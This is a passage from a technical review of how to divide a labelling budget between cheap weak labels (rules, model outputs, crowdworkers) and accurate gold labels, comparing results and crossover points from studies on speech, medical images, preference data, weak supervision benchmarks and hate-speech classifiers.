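Training on ten hours of gold transcripts worked far better than training on 5,000 hours of weak ones, and using both in sequence worked better still. But Attia and colleagues got almost half of that improvement over gold-only training without any weak transcripts, by having a model trained on gold transcripts transcribe another 40 hours and adding the results to the training data.

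The weak transcripts already existed, so using them added nothing to the labelling cost. Attia and colleagues put the price of accurate transcription at upwards of $150 an hour, or about $1,500 for the 10 hours of gold transcripts. A developer who had to buy the weak transcripts would pay $5,000 even at $1 an hour, enough for another 33 hours of gold. No model in the study was trained on 43 hours of gold transcripts, so the results don't show whether the weak ones would have been worth buying.

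In a second experiment, with recordings of TED talks, a model trained only on ten minutes or even an hour of accurate transcripts learned nothing useful. Mallen and Belrose's gold-only runs also showed no improvement at first. Attia and colleagues then trained a model on the full set of talks after misspelling or deleting every word in the transcripts. Adding ten minutes of accurate transcripts, which cost around $25 to produce, cut that model's word error rate from 52.4% to 24.5%. The accurate transcripts were of little use alone but very useful after training on weak labels, which is the main argument for using both.

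### When free weak labels still do harm

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, found that weak labels can lower accuracy even if they cost nothing. Their weak labeller was BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and captions, which labelled images without any examples. They added up to 50,000 of its labels to sets of gold labels and trained smaller image classifiers on the combined data. On microscope images of lymph nodes, where the task was to detect cancer, the results were as follows, measured by AUC:

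| Gold labels | Gold-only | With 1,000 weak labels | With 50,000 weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.830 | 0.846 |
| 50 | 0.832 | 0.834 | 0.846 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.855 | 0.851 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.908 | 0.857 |
| 5,000 | 0.970 | 0.954 | 0.874 |

The crossover came at about 100 gold labels. It came between 20 and 50 on photographs of skin lesions, and between 250 and 500 on chest X-rays. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that weak labels help only while the gold-only classifier is less accurate than the weak labeller, and afterwards pull the classifier back towards the labeller's mistakes.

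These comparisons hold the number of gold labels equal and treat weak labels as free, which favours weak labels. Ten gold labels and 1,000 weak ones did about as well as 50 gold labels, so the 1,000 weak labels replaced about 40 gold ones and were worth buying only if a gold label cost more than 25 times as much as a weak one. Ten gold labels and 50,000 weak ones did worse than 100 gold labels, so the 50,000 weak labels replaced fewer than 90 gold ones and were worth buying only if a gold label cost more than 550 times as much. Labels from an existing model may well be that cheap, but labels from human non-experts are not.

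Some of the harm came from pooling the labels with equal weight, as Xu and colleagues did, because 100 gold labels among 50,000 weak ones had almost no influence on training. The losses were smaller with fewer weak labels. Training methods designed for noisy labels recovered 0.11 to 0.13 of AUC on the skin images at 1,000 gold labels but did not move the crossover. Training on the gold labels in a second stage might have avoided more of the damage. At large budgets, weak labels mostly wasted money in Mallen and Belrose's experiment, but in Xu and colleagues' experiment they also made the classifier worse.

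In the same study, Xu and colleagues also compared random and systematic errors at the same error rate. BiomedCLIP mislabelled 27.2% of the lymph-node images, so they flipped 27.2% of the correct labels at random. Training on 10 gold labels and 50,000 labels with these random errors gave an AUC of 0.946, which gold-only training reached with between 1,000 and 5,000 labels. The formula for random errors would value the 50,000 at about 10,400 gold labels, which overestimates their value by a factor of at least two. The overestimate was much larger for BiomedCLIP's own labels, which had the same error rate but replaced fewer than 90 gold labels.

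On chest X-rays the ranking reversed, and the model's labels were slightly better than randomly flipped ones. Many of the 15 findings are rare. If a condition appears in 2% of images and 28.3% of labels flip at random, only about 5% of the images labelled "yes" actually show it. BiomedCLIP could judge only whether an X-ray looked abnormal, but an abnormal-looking X-ray is still more likely than a normal one to show any particular disease.

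The benefit of weak labels also varied widely across the 15 X-ray categories, which the average does not show. Weak labels did not help for one category even at the smallest gold budget of 50, but for pneumonia they still helped at 5,000. A developer who chose one mixture for the whole task would therefore buy too many weak labels for some categories and too few for others.

### Preference labels

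Preference data are closer to the labels developers use to train chatbots. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, compared two ways of using 500 human-labelled pairs of replies. In one, they trained the chatbot on the pairs directly. In the other, they used the pairs to train a simple classifier on the chatbot's internal activity, had the classifier label 50,000 more pairs, and trained the chatbot on those.

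Both methods used the same human labels, so this comparison includes the cost of building the weak labeller. It assumes only that the extra unlabelled pairs are free. A language model judged which chatbot gave better replies to 500 prompts. For the largest model, Qwen 3 14B, the chatbot trained on weak labels won 47.0% of the comparisons and lost 28.6%, and the rest were ties. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 41.2% and 30.2%. For the other three models, the win and loss rates differed by less than 4 points in either direction, which is within chance for 500 comparisons.

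Galatolo and Beloucif next kept the weak method at 500 human labels and increased the number for the direct method. The direct method overtook the weak one between 1,000 and 2,500 labels for four of the five models, and was already slightly ahead at 1,000 for the fifth, Gemma 3 4B. The weak labels were thus worth roughly 500 to 2,000 additional human labels, with no clear trend by model size.

All of these runs used direct preference optimisation, a common way of training on pairs of replies that is sensitive to wrong labels. Galatolo and Beloucif expect the crossover to come later with methods that tolerate errors better. Their results with one such method, IPO, are hard to interpret because, on one dataset, chatbots trained on random labels usually beat those trained on the classifier's labels. This suggests that something other than label quality decided the outcome.

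The human labels were also noisy, as people who judged the same pairs agreed only about 63% of the time. The classifier matched the recorded labels 57–62% of the time. The two sources were therefore much closer in quality than the price of human labelling would suggest, which helps the weak method. The direct method might have needed fewer labels to beat the weak method if careful experts had provided them.

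### Choosing a mixture in advance

A developer has to choose a split before seeing any of these curves, but the exact split may not matter much. At $1,025, Mallen and Belrose's basic method reached 82% with 30% weak labels and about 980 gold ones. With uncertainty sampling, it reached the same 82% on the same budget using 90% weak labels and only about 540 gold ones.

*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) reports similar tolerance in how an annotation budget is divided between written example answers and feedback for reinforcement learning. A wide range of splits came within 2–10% of the best result, and the range widened as models grew. Good splits for small models also worked for large ones, including when the two kinds of annotation had different prices. If this carries over to gold and weak labels, a developer could try several mixtures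 on a small model and use the best one for the large model. Tests on the small model might favour too many weak labels, since larger models need fewer gold ones.

Xu and colleagues propose a simpler check: adding the weak labels only if the gold-only classifier scores below the weak labeller on a validation set. The check needs only 10 to 50 gold validation labels and was right in 39 of 42 cases, including all 30 in which the difference was statistically significant.

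The rule makes sense when weak labels are free and the student can't do much better than its labeller. A strong pretrained model often can, so a developer who follows the rule may drop weak labels that would still have helped. The rule also doesn't account for prices. If the weak labels cost money, a gold-only classifier that scores below the weak labeller might score above it if that money were spent on more gold labels instead.

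## The dispute over clean validation labels in weak supervision

Xu and colleagues' check needs 10 to 50 gold validation labels, and a developer could train on those labels instead. Researchers have argued over this choice since 2023 in programmatic weak supervision, where people write short programs to label data rather than labelling each example by hand. The dispute arose because many of the field's methods relied on gold validation labels that nobody counted as training data.

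### How labelling rules produce training data

*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a three-stage system. In the first stage, experts write rules that each either label an example or abstain. For a task about chemicals that cause diseases, one rule looks for the word "causes" between the two names. It labels the pair "yes" if the chemical comes first and "no" if the disease does, and abstains if the word is missing. Other rules use a database or the predictions of an existing model.

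The second stage combines the rules' votes into one label per example. A majority vote is the simplest way, but Snorkel gives more weight to rules that seem more accurate, and it estimates their accuracy without gold labels. This is possible because accurate rules tend to agree. Suppose that three rules answer every yes-or-no question and make independent errors. If rules i and j have accuracies a_i and a_j, they agree with probability a_i a_j + (1 − a_i)(1 − a_j). Let c_ij be twice that probability minus 1. Then c_ij = (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1), and

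(2a_1 − 1)² = c_12 × c_13 / c_23

If rules 1 and 2 agree on 74% of examples, rules 1 and 3 on 66%, and rules 2 and 3 on 62%, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Rule 1 is therefore 90% accurate, provided it does better than chance. The calculation goes wrong if two rules make the same mistakes, because it treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Snorkel tries to detect such dependencies.

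In the third stage, a model trains on the combined labels and can learn to handle examples that no rule covers. In a search for chemical reactions in scientific abstracts, the combined rules found 22% of the true cases, and the model trained on their labels found 39%.

Snorkel needs no hand-labelled training set, but Ratner and colleagues assume a small labelled development set. People consult this set while writing rules, and the researchers also used it to choose the final model's settings.

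Ratner and colleagues also compared rule writing with hand labelling over the same number of hours. Fourteen researchers spent seven hours learning the system, including two and a half hours writing rules to find married couples in news articles. Their models were compared with models trained on seven hours of hand labelling by crowdworkers, or about 2,500 labels at ten seconds each. The models were scored by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. The rule writers' models averaged 30.4, and those trained on hand labels averaged 20.9.

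That result favours rules, though an hour of a biomedical researcher's time costs more than an hour of a crowdworker's. The final model was an LSTM, a type of network common before large pretrained language models, and a pretrained model might have scored higher with the same hand labels. Individual rule writers' scores also ranged from 12.0 to 48.7, so a developer who hires only one takes a considerable risk.

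### The critique: train on the validation labels

In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested what weak supervision adds to a pretrained model. They used eight English datasets from WRENCH, a public collection that supplies weak labels, mostly from rules, for each dataset. Four are for text classification, two for identifying relations between things mentioned in a sentence, and two for marking names. The final model was always RoBERTa-base, a pretrained language model from 2019.

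They compared five ways of training on the weak labels. The simplest was ordinary fine-tuning. L2R weights each weak label so that the model does well on gold validation labels, and MLC uses the gold labels to learn how to correct the weak ones. BOND and COSINE retrain the model on its own predictions, and COSINE had the best published results on WRENCH.

All five methods used gold validation labels, at least to choose settings such as the learning rate and when to stop training. WRENCH supplies about 200 to 12,000 of these labels per dataset. *Losses over Labels* (2022) had already pointed out that there are often enough of them to train a model, and had included a model trained on them as a baseline. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the full validation sets alone, it beat all five methods in almost every case.

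They then replaced the gold validation labels with weak ones. Every method had done better than the weak labels themselves when validated on gold labels, but now the methods barely improved on the weak labels and did no better than with settings picked at random.

A likely reason is that RoBERTa, like Burns and colleagues' students in reward modelling, did best early in training and then drifted towards the weak labels. Models that drift this way score better on a weak validation set, so using one to decide when to stop means stopping too late. Weak validation labels don't always fail. Mallen and Belrose used them to stop their weak stage and still got useful models, although they had tuned their learning rates with gold labels from other tasks.

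Next, Zhu and colleagues tested whether weak supervision does better when gold labels are scarce. COSINE trained on all the weak labels and used a small gold set for validation, while the gold-only model trained on the same gold set with fixed settings and no validation. With fewer than 5 gold labels per class (that is, per possible answer), COSINE scored higher. With 10 per class, LoRA, a gold-only fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added parameters, was ahead on three of the four text-classification tasks. On the fourth, sorting news by topic, COSINE still led LoRA by about one point at 20 per class, though another fine-tuning method beat COSINE there. On the relation tasks, gold-only fine-tuning needed 10 to 20 labels per class to overtake COSINE.

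In the two name-tagging tasks, 50 gold sentences were enough to beat COSINE on CoNLL-03, which has four types of name, but it took 400 on OntoNotes, which has 18. COSINE trained on about 290 times as many weakly labelled sentences for OntoNotes, so the weak labels there were worth buying only if a gold sentence cost more than about 290 times as much as a weak one.

### Training on both kinds of label

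This test puts the weak method at a disadvantage because COSINE never trains on the gold labels. Zhu and colleagues therefore continued training the weakly trained models on the gold labels, in the same two-stage order that Mallen and Belrose used. Most methods improved. Ordinary fine-tuning improved the most, and then matched or beat the more elaborate methods, which need far more computing time. With 50 gold labels per class, or 500 sentences, the weak stage added less than one point over gold-only training on six of the eight datasets.

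Zhang and colleagues, who wrote the main reply to the critique, successfully reproduced these results. The table gives the accuracy from their own runs on five of the datasets:

| Dataset and number of classes | Gold-only, 5 per class | Weak then gold, 5 per class | Gold-only, 50 per class | Weak then gold, 50 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, news topics (4) | 76.9% | 82.0% | 87.5% | 87.1% |
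| Yelp, business reviews (2) | 76.7% | 91.5% | 94.7% | 94.3% |
| IMDb, film reviews (2) | 63.0% | 79.4% | 86.8% | 88.9% |
| TREC, types of question (6) | 60.3% | 81.5% | 91.1% | 91.0% |
| ChemProt, chemicals and proteins (10) | 42.0% | 57.3% | 70.7% | 73.7% |

The weak labels added between 5 and 21 points with 5 gold labels per class, but at most 3 points with 50 per class. On AG News and IMDb, training on weak labels alone beat the two-stage method at 5 gold labels per class, so a second stage with very few gold labels can reduce performance.

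To find out which gold labels help most in the second stage, Zhu and colleagues also varied the share that agreed with the weak label for the same example. Accuracy dropped substantially when more than 70% agreed, and the best share was around 50%. A gold label that contradicts the rules teaches the model something the rules got wrong, whereas one that agrees may reinforce the rules' other biases. But a developer can't select the contradictions without buying the labels first. In a random sample, gold labels agree with the weak ones about as often as the weak ones are right, which is 81% of the time on AG News and 55% on ChemProt. More accurate rules therefore leave fewer useful contradictions in a sample of the same size.

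### The reply: harder tasks and better rules

Zhang and colleagues accepted the findings on the old datasets but argued that the datasets were too easy. Most have few classes, roughly equal numbers of examples in each, and questions that anyone can answer. The datasets' rules could also be better. In response, Zhang and colleagues built the BoxWRENCH benchmark, which includes Banking77 (bank customers' queries, sorted into 77 purposes), Amazon31 (product reviews, sorted into 31 categories) and Claude9 (sentences from online terms of service, sorted into eight types of unfair term and a ninth class for the rest).

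Among the new datasets, Banking77 and Amazon31 have crossover points above 1,000 gold labels, and Claude9 has none up to 200. On four of the six older datasets, the crossover came below 200. Most of the difference between the Banking77 result and Zhu and colleagues' 10 labels per class comes from the units, since 1,000 labels across 77 classes is only about 13 per class.

| Dataset | Gold labels | Gold labels per class | Gold-only | Weak then gold |
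|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 63 | 0.8 | 23.6% | 56.5% |
| Banking77 | 250 | 3 | 57.1% | 75.2% |
| Banking77 | 500 | 6 | 75.2% | 82.2% |
| Banking77 | 1,000 | 13 | 84.9% | 86.5% |
| Amazon31 | 363 | 12 | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Amazon31 | 726 | 23 | 70.0% | 71.0% |
| Amazon31 | 1,451 | 47 | 73.6% | 74.3% |
| Amazon31 | 5,805 | 187 | 79.0% | 79.2% |

On Banking77, weak labels help a great deal when there are fewer than 5 gold labels per class, but their advantage shrinks to 1.6 points by 13 per class. Zhu and colleagues' rule of thumb would have predicted this quite well. Counting labels per class is valid, but a budget depends on the total because developers pay for each label. At $1 per label, 10 per class costs $20 on a yes-or-no task and $770 on Banking77.

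Amazon31 fits less well, because 1,000 labels is 32 per class and the two-stage method was still slightly ahead at 187. The two teams measured different things. Zhu and colleagues' figure of 10 per class is the point where gold-only training overtakes COSINE, which used gold labels only for validation. Zhang and colleagues' crossover is the point where it overtakes a model that also trained on the gold labels, which is much harder. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, COSINE did slightly worse than gold-only training on both Banking77 and Amazon31.

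The advantage on Amazon31 was also small: 1 point with 23 labels per class and 0.7 points with 47. Zhu and colleagues similarly found an advantage of less than 1 point with 50 labels per class on most datasets. With 5,805 labels, the gap of 0.2 points was no larger than the variation between runs. "Beyond 1,000" is accurate, but a developer with 1,000 gold labels would hardly notice the difference.

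### Rare classes

Claude9 is a stronger case for weak supervision. More than 90% of its sentences belong to the ninth class, so in a random sample of 200 gold labels, the eight types of unfair term share fewer than 20 examples, or about two each. That is well below the 5 per class at which COSINE won. The average across all nine classes is still 22, at which gold-only training should have caught up by Zhu and colleagues' figure.

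The two-stage method and gold-only training differed much more in macro-averaged F1 than in accuracy. With 200 gold labels, both labelled about 91% of sentences correctly, which a model could nearly match by labelling every sentence "fair". Macro-averaged F1 averages the F1 scores of the nine classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The two-stage method scored 58.2 and gold-only training 34.7. With 50 gold labels, the two-stage method did as well as gold-only training with 200.

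Google's experience with rare classes supports the same conclusion. *Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez et al., 2018) describes two classifiers trained on labels from rules, one for detecting a topic and the other for detecting references to a type of product. Only 0.86% of the test examples were about the topic, and 1.48% mentioned the product. On the topic task, a classifier trained on hand labels needed about 80,000 of them to match the one trained on rules. If the topic was equally rare in the training data, only about 690 of those hand-labelled examples were about it.

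The developers had 11,000 hand labels to consult while they wrote the topic rules and tuned the model. Even counting these labels against the rules, the saving is 69,000 hand labels. On the product task, training on about 12,000 hand labels matched the rules' performance, and the development set alone had 14,000. A model trained only on the development set had an F1 about 5% lower than the rules achieved, so the two sets of hand labels can't have been equally useful. Even so, the saving on this task is doubtful. Both classifiers used logistic regression, a simple method with no pretraining, and a pretrained model might need fewer hand labels.

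### Charging for the rules

Zhang and colleagues addressed the main complaint about validation labels by giving every method the same ones. The weak methods use them to decide when to stop training, and the two-stage and gold-only methods train on them. But writing the rules took additional gold labels, 250 each for Amazon31 and ChemProt and 24 for Claude9. The rules for Banking77 and MASSIVE18, a set of requests to voice assistants, came from an earlier study that used similar development sets.

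The next table adds those labels to the total for gold-only training and compares the accuracy of the two methods at the same number of gold labels. Figures marked "about" are estimates between two measured points.

| Dataset | Weak then gold | Gold-only, with the development examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 75.2% with 250 labels | 75.2% with 500 |
| MASSIVE18 | 84.5% with 254 | 85.5% with 508 |
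| ChemProt, improved rules | 72.6% with 401 | about 74% with 651 |
| Amazon31 | 71.0% with 726 | about 71% with 976 |
| Claude9 (macro-averaged F1) | 34.5 with 50 | about 21 with 74 |

On Banking77, the weak labels replaced exactly as many gold labels as the rule writers had used, and on MASSIVE18 and ChemProt they replaced fewer. They keep a clear advantage only on Claude9, where the count of 24 development examples may understate the work that went into the rules. If those examples were a random sample of sentences, they would contain about two unfair terms, and most of the rules must have come from the legal knowledge of their author, a law graduate student. If they covered all eight types of unfair term, somebody had probably labelled many more sentences to find them.

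A good objection to this accounting is that a developer can use the same gold labels twice, writing rules from 250 examples and then training on those examples in the second stage. On Banking77, a developer with 500 gold labels, half of them also used for the rules, might then come close to 82.2%, compared with 75.2% for gold-only training. The benefit would probably be a little smaller, because rules tend to agree with the gold labels of the examples they were written from, and gold labels that agree with the rules help least. A developer with only 63 gold labels still couldn't get the 33-point gain, the largest on Banking77, because they couldn't write rules from 250 labelled examples.

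If the gold labels serve both purposes, the remaining cost is the rule writers' time, which neither team measured. In the budget equation, rules are nearly all fixed cost. Zhu and colleagues argue that writing rules requires people who know the subject and can program, and that such people are scarcer and more expensive than annotators. *AutoWS-Bench-101* (2022), which is more favourable to weak supervision, also says that good rules often require training experts and revising the rules many times.

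The few published timings allow a rough estimate. *Leveraging Organizational Resources to Adapt Models to New Data Modalities* (2020) reports that writing rules by hand for one task took seven hours of work, spread over days to weeks. On Banking77, gold-only training would need roughly 850 labels to reach the 82.2% that the two-stage method reached with 500. The rules therefore save about 350 labels, or about an hour of labelling at ten seconds per label. If writing the 209 rules for Banking77 also took seven hours, and rule writers and labellers earned the same hourly pay, the rules were worth writing only if a gold label took more than about 72 seconds. Choosing among 77 purposes takes longer than answering yes or no, but probably less than 72 seconds for someone who knows the list.

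The answer changes when each gold label needs slow, expert work. The rules for Claude9 saved about 150 gold labels at a score of 34.5. If a lawyer needs three minutes to judge a sentence, 150 labels take seven and a half hours, so the rules save about as much time as they take to write, even at that low score.

Other methods still need human work but divide it differently. In a user study in *Interactive Weak Supervision* (2020), a computer proposed rules for labelling images, and people only judged whether each rule was good. A judgement took 8.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds to label one image, so 100 judgements took as much time as about 215 labels. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) repairs faulty rules automatically using a small set of gold labels, which also count toward the labelling budget.

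### When rules are worth writing

The quality of the rules affects the result as much as the task does. The original keyword rules for ChemProt gave the right label in 55% of the cases they covered. Zhang and colleagues consulted a doctoral student in neuroscience and revised the rules. The keyword "not" also matched words such as "notable", so they added spaces around it. They dropped a rule based on the word "induce" because it was too general, and made other rules check where the chemical and the protein appeared in the sentence. The revised rules gave the right label in 63% of the cases they covered.

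The crossover in macro-averaged F1 moved from 800 gold labels to about 1,600, or from 80 per class to 160. Zhu and colleagues' results on ChemProt therefore depended partly on rules that an expert could improve in obvious ways. The gain in accuracy was smaller. With 803 gold labels, the two-stage method scored 77.8% with the new rules, compared with 77.3% for gold-only training, so most of the benefit at that budget was probably in the rarer classes.

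Rules are also easier to reuse than labels. Zhang and colleagues used a translation service to turn Chinese and Japanese voice-assistant requests into English, applied the existing English rules, and trained a model for each language on the results. Training on gold labels alone took more than 1,000 labels in each language to match these models. If the original rules took 250 gold labels to write, dividing that number among English, Chinese and Japanese gives about 83 per language, plus the cost of translation. Google had a similar reason to prefer rules for its product classifier. When it expanded the category to include accessories and parts, it had to relabel or discard every example already labelled "no", whereas a developer could express the new definition in eight rules.

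The objection to elaborate weak-supervision methods still largely holds. The favourable results in BoxWRENCH come mostly from a majority vote followed by ordinary fine-tuning, first on weak labels and then on gold ones. Zhang and colleagues tried more complicated ways of combining the votes and training on them, and found no consistent improvement. A developer who has decided to write rules can therefore start with the simple method.

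Language models could lower the fixed cost by writing the rules. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026), which used GPT-4.1 to generate some of its rules, puts the cost of labelling 1,000 examples at $0.005 to $0.13. Zhang and colleagues had less success with the older GPT-4o. Its rules covered more cases than their hand-written ones but were right only 26% of the time on Amazon31, compared with 70% for the hand-written rules, and only 15% on Claude9, compared with 91%.

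## Language-model labels against purchased human labels

A language model can also label each example, often for a fraction of a cent. A developer can train on those labels, pay people for labels, or combine the two. In most studies of this choice, the trained model is smaller than the labeller, because a small classifier is cheaper to run on millions of posts. It therefore has less room to improve on its labels than a weak-to-strong student, which is stronger than its labeller.

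### Equal budgets in 2021 and 2023

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?*, compared GPT-3 labels with human labels at equal dollar budgets on nine tasks, including sentiment, news topics and summarisation. They took the human price, $0.11 for a short text, from Google Cloud. A GPT-3 sentiment label cost about $0.0023 with two worked examples in the prompt.

On the sentiment task, $1.10 of GPT-3 labels gave the same accuracy as $27.50 of human labels, a saving of 96%. The $27.50 buys 250 human labels, while the $1.10 buys about 380 machine labels after paying for the two human labels in the prompt. A machine label was therefore about two thirds as useful as a human one, at a fiftieth of the price. Savings on the other tasks ranged from 50% to 94%.

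In Wang and colleagues' experiments, human labels gave better results than GPT-3 labels when the budget was large. However, each task had at most 5,120 examples. On the sentiment task, labelling all of them cost about $12 with GPT-3 and $563 with people, so any money beyond the first $12 could buy only human labels. Mixtures of the two beat either source alone at small budgets, but Wang and colleagues report the best result over several splits and prompt lengths, which favours whichever option has the most variants.

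In *Distill or Annotate?*, Kang, Xu and Ritter (2023) compared two ways of spending the same money to train T5-Small. One was to buy more human labels. The other was to fine-tune T5-XXL, which has about 180 times as many parameters, on a set of human labels and use its predictions on unlabelled text as weak labels for T5-Small. They priced these weak labels by computing time, at $1.875 per GPU-hour.

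One task was to mark the entities in laboratory instructions, starting with 1,000 human labels. Spending another $500 on 1,923 more human labels gave an F1 of 62.7, while spending it on 111,000 weak labels from a fine-tuned large model gave 70.8. On fact-checking, $101 of computing did as well as $1,032 of extra human labels. Human labels did better in a few cases where fine-tuning the large model used up most of the money. For example, with 5,000 starting labels and $100 to spend on the laboratory task, fine-tuning left only enough for 7,000 weak labels, and buying 384 human labels instead scored 3 points higher.

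These savings apply to a developer who needs a small model. After training on the first 1,000 human labels, T5-XXL scored 72.4 on the laboratory task, higher than any T5-Small trained on its predictions. For a developer who can use the large model, training it on human labels alone was cheaper and more accurate.

### Recent comparisons at unequal cost

Later studies often compare equal numbers of labels rather than equal spending. In the TikTok study by Hakimi and colleagues, training on 3,800 labels from GPT-5.2 worked as well as training on 3,800 from crowdworkers, or slightly better. With 24,774 machine labels, three of four classifiers beat their human-trained versions by 0.024 to 0.045 in macro-averaged F1, and the fourth fell short by 0.022. Each human training label came from a single crowdworker, so the study compared GPT-5.2 labels with another weak source of labels.

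*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) reports a better result for human labels. Training on 1,497 manual labels gave an F1 about 3 points higher than training on the same number of machine labels, and 1.1 to 2.3 points higher than training on 11,451 machine labels. The machine labels cost less than $0.70 in total. At the $0.05 per judgement that Hakimi and colleagues paid, the manual labels would cost about $75, and $0.70 would buy only 14 of them.

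But the researchers also compared three candidate labellers on 1,000 tweets. If people labelled those tweets at the same price, that adds about $50 to the cost of the machine labels. The totals are then about $75 and $51, and buying the manual labels seems reasonable.

### Adapting a hate-speech classifier

*Self-Train, Then Buy* gives a fuller comparison because it varies the number of purchased labels while keeping the machine labels fixed. The classifier, BERT, is a small and fairly old language model. It has already been trained on one of three hate-speech datasets and is then adapted to another, giving six pairings. LLaMA-3 8B scores every unlabelled post in the new dataset with ten differently worded prompts. If its average probability for "hateful" or "not hateful" is at least 85%, the post is added to the training set with that label.

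Without any purchased labels, mean AUC was 0.672 for BERT as it stood and 0.647 after BERT trained on its own confident predictions. Training on LLaMA's labels raised it to 0.861. LLaMA itself scored 0.874. The experimenters then added purchased human labels, which replaced LLaMA's label wherever a post had both:

| Labels used to adapt BERT | 200 purchased | 1,000 purchased | 2,000 purchased |
|---|---|---|---|
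| Human only, chosen at random | 0.765 | 0.852 | 0.891 |
| LLaMA plus human, chosen at random | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| LLaMA plus human, where BERT and LLaMA disagree | 0.863 | 0.883 | 0.906 |
| LLaMA plus human, where LLaMA is unsure | 0.869 | 0.891 | 0.905 |

Human-only training passed 0.861 between 1,000 and 2,000 labels, so LLaMA's labels were more useful than 1,000 human labels. The random mixture still outperformed human-only training at 2,000 labels, but its lead had shrunk from 0.100 to 0.008.

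The study's own crossover point is instead the number of human labels a mixture needs to beat the best method that uses no human labels, including LLaMA itself. That number was 200 on Davidson, a set of tweets; 400 to 600 on HatEval, which covers hatred of women and immigrants; and 800 on HateXplain, which also includes posts from the network Gab. Training on human labels alone reached the same point within 2,000 labels on only two of the six pairings.

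The range of 200 to 800 is somewhat optimistic because it uses whichever mixed method did best on the test set. With randomly chosen purchases, the range is 200 to 1,600. The crossing point is also a poor guide to the size of the gain. The mixture crossed first on Davidson, yet even 2,000 human labels added only 0.005 to the AUC there, compared with about 0.07 on HatEval.

The study counts only human labels towards the budget and treats LLaMA's as free. It also does not test LLaMA fine-tuned on the purchased labels, which would be the gold-only baseline for a strong model. A developer who can afford to run LLaMA on every post would need that result before buying labels for BERT.

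### Choosing which labels to buy

As with labelling rules, a gold label is most useful when it corrects a wrong weak one. LLaMA's label was wrong for 25.5% of the posts that the experimenters chose at random and 39.7% of those they chose because BERT and LLaMA disagreed most. Some of these wrong labels had missed the 85% threshold and were not in the training set, so only 19.1% of random purchases and 27.3% of those chosen by disagreement replaced a wrong training label. Each correction therefore took about 5.2 purchases when posts were chosen at random and 3.7 when they were chosen by disagreement.

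The extra corrections had only a small effect on the classifier. Choosing which labels to buy by disagreement was slightly worse than choosing at random at 200 labels and 0.007 better at 2,000. It raised AUC by about 0.03 on the two HatEval pairings but lowered it by 0.018 on one HateXplain pairing. Buying labels where LLaMA was unsure was more reliable, and on HateXplain it reached the crossover at 800 labels, compared with 1,200 and 1,600 for random purchases.

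In earlier work, Wang and colleagues asked for human labels on the examples where GPT-3 was least confident. On question classification, this raised accuracy from 77% to 80% at a budget of $2.20, a slightly larger gain than the best from Mallen and Belrose's uncertainty sampling. Choosing examples well is worth trying because it takes no extra labels, but with 200 purchased labels in the hate-speech study, the choice of examples changed mean AUC by less than 0.01, compared with 0.100 from adding LLaMA's labels.

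Selection by uncertainty misses errors that the labeller makes with confidence. On HateXplain, 35.2% of LLaMA's confident labels were wrong, and 99% of those errors were posts it labelled hateful when the dataset did not. Several of the ten prompts asked whether a post was offensive, whereas HateXplain counts a post as hateful only if most annotators called it hate speech. LLaMA could still score an AUC of 0.877 there, because AUC does not depend on the threshold for labelling a post hateful. A classifier used to remove posts does need the right threshold, and rewriting the prompt might correct thousands of these labels at once.

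### Spending gold labels on the instructions

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested this use of expert time. Their task was to label what tutors do in mathematics lessons, using 29 kinds of tutoring move. Two experts had written a codebook, a document that defines each label and gives examples, and spent six months revising it. The researchers went back to the first version and had six language models apply it to 6,595 remarks by tutors. They then used the remarks on which the models disagreed to get help from the same experts in three ways:

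| Source of the codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy of the models' labels |
|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 53.4% |
| Experts edit revisions proposed by a model | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answer a model's questions about unclear rules | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts label disputed remarks and give reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own revision over six months | about 300 hours on the whole project | 57.8% |

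In the most successful version, each expert labelled 60 remarks, spending just under three minutes on each, and a language model rewrote the codebook from the 120 labels and explanations. The rewritten codebook raised the F1 score from 0.295 to 0.568 on the labels that had caused the most disagreement. Editing a model's draft made almost no difference, probably because the model had no information about which side of each dispute the experts were on.

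Comparing the three hours with the 300 overstates the saving, because the experts had already finished their six months of work and knew the task thoroughly, and the 300 hours also produced thousands of finished labels. The study covers one project with two experts. It does not separate the value of the 120 labels from that of the written reasons, or compare the rewritten codebook with putting the labelled remarks in the prompt.

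*Goldsmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses only 15 gold examples to improve a task definition. GPT-5.5 labels the 15 examples, a language model proposes a new definition based on the worst errors, and the system keeps it only if errors on those same 15 examples fall. After 18 rounds on a task of marking names in 52 languages, GPT-5.5 labelled 14 of the 15 correctly using the revised definition.

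On new text the improvement was much smaller. F1 rose from 72.4 with the original definition to 72.8 with the optimised one, and to 74.0 when the system also looked up similar gold examples for the prompt. Correcting 193 doubtful machine labels and using them as further examples raised it to 81.7. The system chose the definition to fit 15 examples, so near-perfect performance on them is poor evidence that the definition is good.

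The balance was different on reports of drug side effects, where the optimised definition and retrieved examples raised F1 from 66.4 to 71.1, and human corrections raised it to 74.7. A likely reason is that GPT-5.5 can already recognise people, places and organisations, but this dataset's conventions determine where a phrase describing a side effect starts and ends. One result points against this explanation. On the names task, going back to the original definition in the full system with corrections cut F1 to 66.6, which is lower than the same definition scored without corrections and hard to reconcile with the small gain above.

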